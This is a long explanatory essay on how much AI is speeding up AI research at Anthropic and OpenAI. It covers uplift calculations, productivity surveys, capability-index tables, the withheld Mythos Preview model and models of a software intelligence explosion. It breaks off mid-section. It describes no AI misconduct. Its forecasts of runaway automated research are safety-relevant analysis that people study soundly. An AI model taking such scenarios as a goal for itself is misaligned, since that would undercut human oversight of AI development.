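If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the people doing the research by considerably more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

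As in the worked example, researchers speed up only one of the two sources of effective compute, the methods. Suppose methods normally supply a share *a* of all progress. To multiply the overall rate by *s* while training compute grows as before, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

1 + (s − 1)/a

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve three times as fast if they supply half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

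The next step is from methods to the people who develop them. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace at which methods improve is proportional to

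√(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a researcher uplift of 4 to 9. Labour here means how fast researchers work, not how many there are. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That would help much more than hiring nine extra people per researcher, because people in large teams slow each other down.

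Finally, ideas get harder to find. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growing computing power made up for this, and progress kept a steady pace. When the pace doubles, researchers also use up the easy improvements twice as fast. Effective labour then has to grow faster just to hold the new pace, but the number of people still grows at about the old rate, so the extra has to come from AI. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift may be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. A constant uplift would not be enough, so if AI stopped getting better at research tomorrow, progress would gradually slow down again.

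The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming methods supply between half and two-thirds of progress. It attributes the whole acceleration to AI and does not adjust for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speed-up | How much faster methods improve | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.15–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
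| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 (METR's central judgement) | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's analyses) | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 |

The equal weighting of labour and computing power is also an assumption, though a modest change to it makes less difference. Greenblatt has suggested a weight of 0.55 for labour, which would lower the range of 6 to 9 to about 5 to 7. But if computing power were a hard bottleneck, so that researchers could not do more without more of it, no uplift, however large, would double the pace.

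Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the pace of progress doubling without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck, although a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. This inference works only if extra labour caused the doubling. Davidson adds that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. That part needed no extra labour, so we should infer less uplift from AI.

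Cotra points out that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match is also weaker support than it seems, because her calculation could have produced almost any number from 3 to 20.

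### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published more systematic data in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, and stated a weakness for most of it.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This increase is only weak evidence that work has sped up, because the share would be the same if Claude had merely taken over typing from people who then waited for it.

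Output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure measures quantity, not quality, and "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. Some of the new code also does work that is useful but saves no time, because nobody would have done it before. In April, for example, Claude delivered over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

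In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which partly avoids counting extra tasks they took on only because they had AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the real figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

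Two other tests measure what the models can do rather than how much people get done. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. However, people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the task is one narrow part of research. A 52-fold gain on a small model also doesn't mean Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast, since engineers have presumably already found many of the savings there.

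The other test concerns judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person did. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, a score above 50% doesn't mean the model has better judgement than a researcher. The rise over five months is more informative, though it also depends on a Claude model being a fair judge of other Claude models.

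Anthropic also had AI agents carry out a whole research project, choosing their own experiments, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so it may not help build the next frontier model.

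Together, these results are good evidence that AI has taken over much of the execution of research, but weaker evidence of how much the whole process has sped up.

### Why people's own estimates are unreliable

METR has repeatedly found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 it ran a trial in which open-source developers' tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The models were much weaker then, and many of the developers had little experience with such tools, so the slowdown is almost no evidence of how AI affects the speed of work at Anthropic today. The developers' misjudgment is more likely to persist, because it concerns how people perceive their own work.

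Later evidence is more favourable to AI but harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a METR study in which developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these numbers are too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them for an experiment, so the most reliable method of measuring uplift will become unworkable as the uplift grows.

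The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the increase in speed to overstate the increase in value. If AI lets somebody finish five analyses in the time of one, but four were hardly worth doing, they work five times as fast but produce little more of value. A researcher who says "12 times faster" in an emoji poll may be describing speed rather than value.

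The errors could run in either direction. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report as evidence that its models were far from automating research. In its review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions, the coarse answer options and the difficulty of getting calibrated responses, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no.

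Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside party interview employees, managers and leaders, and that Anthropic state precisely how much acceleration it believes is happening and why. METR's interviews that autumn partly followed this recommendation but covered only about 15 people.

### What eight times as much code implies

Code output has an advantage over surveys because it can be measured rather than estimated. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much researcher uplift Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output would imply. Kwa notes that colleagues disagree with some of the assumptions.

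Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift is then

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa varied how easily coding and other research work can replace each other, and the estimated uplift stayed close to 2.8. If they are strong complements, extra code is useless without time to think. Researchers will then have moved their time from coding to thinking, and code output could have risen eightfold only if AI made coding at least 23 times faster. The hours this freed would give an uplift of about 2.75. If they are close substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a 4.2-fold gain in coding speed explains the same output. The uplift is then about 3.1. The estimate changes little because the total amount of code already reflects how people chose to divide their time.

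The calculation is much more sensitive to what the code is worth. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and accounting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in output is only about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about 2. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool at METR for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and some may write more code because they have come to enjoy it.

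But AI surely helps with more than code. If it makes the rest of research just 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

That is far below Cotra's figure of 10, although both describe Anthropic. They differ partly because Kwa counted only coding and used data from the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra was writing about the autumn. Code per person was still growing quickly, rising from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter and 8 times in the second.

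Running Cotra's steps backwards gives an estimate of how much Kwa's uplift would speed up overall progress. An uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 would make methods improve about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. This is below the 1.9 that METR measured on the index since October 2025. The difference could come from AI's help outside coding, or from the non-AI factors that METR thinks were important in late 2025. If non-AI factors explain most of it, AI's share of the acceleration was well under 80% for much of the year and reached that level only recently, if at all. Present evidence gives stronger support to the claim that AI has substantially sped up Anthropic's research than to any particular multiple.

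### An earlier acceleration with another cause

The 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities, which came before AI did much of the research, appears on more than one measure. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares trends on four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked which best predicted the later part.

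Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of two changes that came in the same months, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

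WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on such conditions. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so reinforcement learning works well. METR's result for Anthropic is limited in the same way because it covers well-specified tasks. A company can double its pace of improvement on these tasks and still improve much more slowly at others, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

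Epoch AI's finding doesn't account for the acceleration METR found. METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the later acceleration comes on top of most of that change. But Epoch AI's finding does show that a new training method can at least double the rate of progress, so faster gains on a capability index don't prove that AI is speeding up research. Showing that requires evidence from inside the company about what its researchers did differently, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence.

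### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders know much less about the other leading developers. As of early December 2026, the only assessment of research acceleration featured on the front page of METR's website is of Anthropic. METR has also tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, but that is a separate question from how much those agents speed up research.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday shows that its staff delegate a great deal, but like Anthropic's lines of code, it doesn't measure progress. OpenAI's record of pretraining losses is closer to a measure of results. It bends sharply in early 2026, but as with the AECI trend, the data alone don't establish the cause. Google DeepMind has worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, but METR's front page features no study of how much AI speeds up the company's research.

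METR's figure of 1.4 covers all developers together, with no separate estimate for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. We can't assume that these two companies match Anthropic, because they may use AI differently or have a different balance between researchers and computing power. Their public releases would provide only limited evidence. At Anthropic, part of the acceleration became visible only when METR added unreleased models, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has opened the equivalent data to this kind of assessment.

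## Have recent models been bigger jumps than earlier ones?

Until autumn 2026, new public models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly came out closer together than those of 2024 and differed less from one to the next. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored at least eight points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the previous model in their company's series below, a bigger jump than any earlier one.

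Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The scores up to August come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. For the newest models, *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gives 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Each row in the tables is a model that beat its company's previous best. The tables leave out small models, minor updates to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computing power on each answer.

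| Anthropic | Release | Days since previous row | Score | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | | 126.5 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 112 | 130.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 Oct 2024 | 124 | 134.3 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 125 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 143.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | 144.4 | 1.4 |
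| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | 146.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | 150.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | 155.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | 155.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | 162.5 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 153 | 174 | 11.5 |

| OpenAI | Release | Days since previous row | Score | Jump |
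|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | | 128.8 | |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 122 | 135.8 | 7.0 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.7 | 6.9 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 120 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | 150.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 126 | 153.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | 2.2 |
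| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by Nov 2026 | at most 4 months | 169 | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by 17 Nov 2026 | unknown | about 174 | about 5 |

At OpenAI, the four steps from GPT-4o to GPT-5 averaged 5.3 points, with an average of 113 days between models. The next five steps, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 2.2 points and 67 days. The average jump shrank by nearly 60%, and the average interval by about 40%.

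Anthropic's jumps also shrank, but then began to grow again. They averaged 5.1 points every 120 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.0 points every 68 days from there to Opus 4.5, and 3.1 points every 49 days from there to Fable 5. Progress sped up from about 11 points a year in the middle period to about 23 in the last, so jumps grew even though the intervals between models shrank. But the average jump was still smaller than in 2024. Up to the summer of 2026, faster progress at Anthropic mostly meant more frequent models.

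The two large jumps in the autumn should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so the 11.5-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 covers at least two steps. If the two were equal, each would be about six points, which is large but not unprecedented. Part of GPT-6 Astra's eight-point gain was catching up with Epoch AI's trend for the best models from all companies, which had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol was two points below that trend, and GPT-6 Astra was between one and four points above it.

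Fable 5.2 is harder to fit into the old trend, which would have reached 168 by mid-November. It scored at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval for a new leading model, which ran from 164.5 to 174. GPT-6.2 Astra came close, although Willison (2026) noted that it scored slightly lower on various benchmarks. A fluke is less likely when models from two different companies score this high, but two models are still a small sample.

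The cause of Anthropic's faster pace is in dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer splits the index by developer. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This challenges the idea that METR's baseline for Anthropic already included most of the benefit of reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a reasoning model, did bring a 7.5-point jump in February 2025, but the gains after it were small. OpenAI's latest models are harder to explain this way. OpenAI gained about 13 points in the four months from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be its second acceleration.

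Most of the jumps in 2026 are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and Epoch AI revises scores as results come in. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 2.7 points in an Epoch AI dataset from earlier in the summer and by 4.8 points in September, though neither model had changed.

Safeguards can also hide part of a jump. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters blocked some test questions sent to Fable 5. Evaluators had to count each blocked question as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer it. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its index, Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks. Such a score measures the product customers get better than it measures the model Anthropic's staff can use without the filters.

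### Which model counts as the predecessor?

Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and for much of 2024 and 2025 its best one was a mid-size Sonnet. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 was therefore from a mid-size model to a large one, and the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 was from one model family to another. Neither step shows how much a model of a given size improved.

The history looks different when large models are compared only with other large models. Opus 4 gained 16.5 points over Claude 3 Opus, which came out 15 months earlier. The following Opus models gained 1.4, 5.5, 5.0, 0.9 and 1.8 points, and Opus 5 gained 3.9 in July 2026. Counting from Opus 4, the jumps grow and then shrink, but including Claude 3 Opus makes the first jump by far the largest.

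Whole-number generations give another answer again.

| Comparison | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Opus 4, Opus 5 | 16.5 points in 15 months | 18.6 points in 14 months |
| GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | 23.8 points in 29 months | about 19 points in at most 15 months |
| GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.8 points in 65 days | 3.5 points in 84 days |

By this count, Anthropic's jumps grew slightly over nearly equal intervals. OpenAI's jumps shrank by a fifth while the interval between models roughly halved. But companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, so a generation isn't a natural unit either.

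Whether a new model looks like a jump can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. On this index, GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.4 points above GPT-5.5 but 0.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released on the same day as GPT-5.5. A company deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol needs more testing would care about both comparisons, because a cheaper model with the same ability can reach far more people.

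### The break in OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's pretraining losses changed much more abruptly than its capability scores. Cotra and Denain's fit to 13 OpenAI models shows loss falling 7.1 times faster after a break in the trend in February 2026. Perplexity falls by about 14% a year at the later rate, compared with about 2% before. In the nine months after the break, loss fell as much as it would have in more than five years at the old rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased model that OpenAI also plotted, which had an even lower loss.

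Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence that pre-training can still improve. That is a fair reading of 2026, but it doesn't explain why the improvement came so suddenly.

gw's rival explanation, that two years of delayed improvements arrived together with Spud, also involves computing power, and gw thinks METR should have discussed it. OpenAI would have had more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used, and could have trained several larger models in quick, perhaps overlapping, succession. gentic.news identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, and reports that it had a new design and a new mix of training data. It also reports that OpenAI halted its Sora video project to free computing power for it.

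The losses complicate this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a large model from February 2025. If Spud was GPT-5.5, it brought OpenAI's pretraining back to a level it had already reached, and most of the further fall in loss came afterwards, on the way to GPT-6.2. A stock of old ideas can explain the recovery, but gw's account relies on the unused computing power and the larger runs that followed to explain the further fall. That part has some support, since Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model from Stargate, the company's data-centre programme.

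Whoever decided to train or release GPT-6.2 faced a very large advance over GPT-5.2 in pretraining, whether or not automated AI research contributed to the fall in loss. It may have, but the losses can't show how much.

Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into smaller tokens than GPT-4o and later models, which lowers their loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would look smaller than it was, and the later break would look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

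Training data may be a bigger problem, because a model trained on more code, or on code in OpenAI's style, could predict the company's test sample better without being better at much else. Patel and Han had trained their own small models on different data, so they compared them on ten benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed dataset. If Spud did have a new data mix, that may explain some of the fall. But a sevenfold change is a lot for such effects to explain, and GPT-6 Astra also did very well on tests unrelated to OpenAI's code. Latent Space reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

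### Why the capability indices show no such break

On Epoch AI's index, the best scores rose almost linearly from late 2024 to the summer of 2026, both while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat and after it began to fall quickly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR proposed an explanation on 5 December. Megan Kinniment and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements in what a model can do with ten thousand tokens of reasoning.

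If so, the index could have kept rising at a steady pace while the source of progress changed. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 could have come mostly from better use of long reasoning, and later gains more from pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. If it is right, a break in loss need not produce an equally large jump in capability. The high November scores may also be the start of a break in the index, which a trend fitted to data up to June could not show.

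Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. So less than a month after Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic had measured another large jump that no public table includes.

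### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide what to do with a model far more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, describes Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The company had released Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model, 61 days earlier. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, says staff began using an early version on 24 February. That was 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6 and six weeks before the public learned what the new model could do.

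The title of the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the jump. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year on its internal index, eight months of progress comes to about ten points. Those points can't be added directly to the public table. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with few results connecting it to the public scores. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

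Anthropic also tested whether the trend had steepened. It fitted one line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. When a single new model is at the end of the later line, its score largely determines the slope, so a high ratio could reflect either a faster trend or one unusually strong model.

Opus 4.7, released nine days after the system card, suggested that the jump was specific to Mythos Preview. Anthropic found Opus 4.7 close to the trend from before Mythos Preview, and it scored only 0.9 points above Opus 4.6 on the public index. If AI had suddenly made all of Anthropic's research much faster, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, although it may have relied on older pretraining. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, which would explain why the gain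 didn't carry over.

The timing also counts against automation as the main cause. In March 2026, AI did only 1% of Anthropic's research and development on its own, and staff had been using Mythos Preview since February. Earlier models had helped with coding, so automation may have contributed. dprkay redrew Anthropic's index in several ways and suspects a large jump at Mythos Preview followed by a moderate acceleration, partly because Anthropic used the model internally. A line 1.63 times as steep after the jump fits the data well. The model's size could then explain the jump, and automation could explain some of the faster progress afterwards.

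Anthropic could have trained a "larger" model without using an enormous amount of computing power by the industry's standards. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which scored only 147 in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26. But McCandlish was describing most models, not all, and gave no figure for Mythos Preview, so its scale remains an inference.

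#### What it could do, and what Anthropic decided

A cyberattack requires finding a weakness in a program and then building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test exploit building, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that releasing the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers zero-day exploits (ones that use flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) for essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser.

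Anthropic decided against a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of cyber defence partners so that they could use the same skills to find and fix flaws. This was the first time the company had published a system card for a model it wasn't selling generally. Mowshowitz could name only one earlier language model that a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2, and the worry then was much vaguer.

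The restriction was also a way to gain time. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters on dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted. The company had decided separately on internal use, limited outside use and general release, and it reached a different answer for each.

Not everyone thought the advance was so large. One of the most striking results came from a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can safely stage attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a company network, which Anthropic estimated would take an expert over ten hours. *How good is Mythos?* objects that it managed this in at least one of ten attempts, and that Opus 4.6 had already come very close. On this evidence, Mythos Preview was only a small improvement over Opus 4.6 on this test, even though it was the first to finish.

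The objection is right about measurement, but an attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may gain nothing. Suppose a model has the same probability of succeeding at each step, independently of the others. At 95% per step, it completes all 32 in 0.95^32, or 19%, of its attempts. At 98%, it completes all 32 in 52% of attempts, so a gain of three percentage points per step makes a successful attack almost three times as likely.

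Similarly, a few index points can change a benchmark score a great deal. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score at each level of the index. Scores rise fastest in the middle of the curve. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026 and Fable 5 scored 88%. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the index. A logistic curve through those two results rises from 30% to 70% over five index points in the middle, but only from 95% to 99% over five points near the top.

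A five-point jump can barely change a model's usefulness on one task but take it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on another. Mythos Preview's advance mattered most in exploit development, where Anthropic judged the improvement large enough to withhold the model.

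## How large could the jumps become?

People have directed the research behind all the jumps so far. If AI took over all of that research, progress could keep getting faster, or it could speed up once and then slow down. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought tried to work out whether automation would cause a software intelligence explosion, which would need no extra chips.

### How the feedback loop works

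Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that can train one can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The copies look for better software, and each improvement either lets more of them run on the same chips or makes them better at research. Either way, a larger effective workforce then looks for the next improvement.

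But further improvements get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these two effects compete. In it, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| Doubling | Workforce | Papers needed if progress fades | Time | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Time |
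|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 AI | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 AIs | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 AIs | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling of efficiency takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up, because the workforce writing them has doubled. If each doubling takes three times as many papers, progress slows down. In the accelerating case, the calculation gives infinite efficiency after eight months, though real progress would run into physical limits first.

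The outcome depends on a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research effort so far, so 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100 people working for a year. Software "doubles" when an improvement raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Each doubling then takes

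2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and the first five take about 300 days. If r is 3, each takes 37% less time than the one before, and the first five take about 73 days. Even when r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson consider a gain of that size very roughly similar to a year of current progress from all sources, including new chips. Progress could therefore stay fast for about a year even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

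### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r for fully automated research yet, so researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast human research effort grew. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, but they warn readers to be especially sceptical of that figure. Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider more relevant to frontier AI, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

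These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for new abilities and improvements after pretraining. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year. Both adjustments are largely guesswork. Davidson and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and give about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate.

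Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The pace of progress doubles after software has doubled r/(r − 1) times, which means six doublings if r is 1.2 and about two if r is 1.9.

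History may also be a poor guide. Headcount is a crude measure of research effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse. The image-recognition data measure the computing power needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. More seriously, growing computing power kept letting researchers work at scales where nobody had yet looked for better algorithms. Each new scale may have had its own easy improvements, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not reach new scales. Eventually r must also fall below 1, because what software can achieve on given hardware is limited. Nobody knows how far above human level that limit is.

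AI could also improve the hardware. Davidson and colleagues think acceleration is about 75% likely if AI also designs better chips, and about 90% likely if AI and robots make the chips too. But these feedback loops involve factories and would take longer to affect a company's next model.

All these calculations assume that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a world in which people still have to do some of the tasks, and a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In that world, better software produces more AI labour per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The extra labour has limited value unless that share also shrinks, because running more copies of an AI system doesn't help with tasks it can't do. The paper leaves out a further constraint, the computing power that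 experiments need.

### Can more research labour replace experiments?

Researchers have to test a new training method before they know it works, and tests use chips. If every idea needed a large test, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. But they might learn more with the same chips by designing better experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without more experiments. If it is 1, research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used to estimate researcher uplift. The table shows how much total research effort grows when labour increases and computing power doesn't, assuming the two start out equally important.

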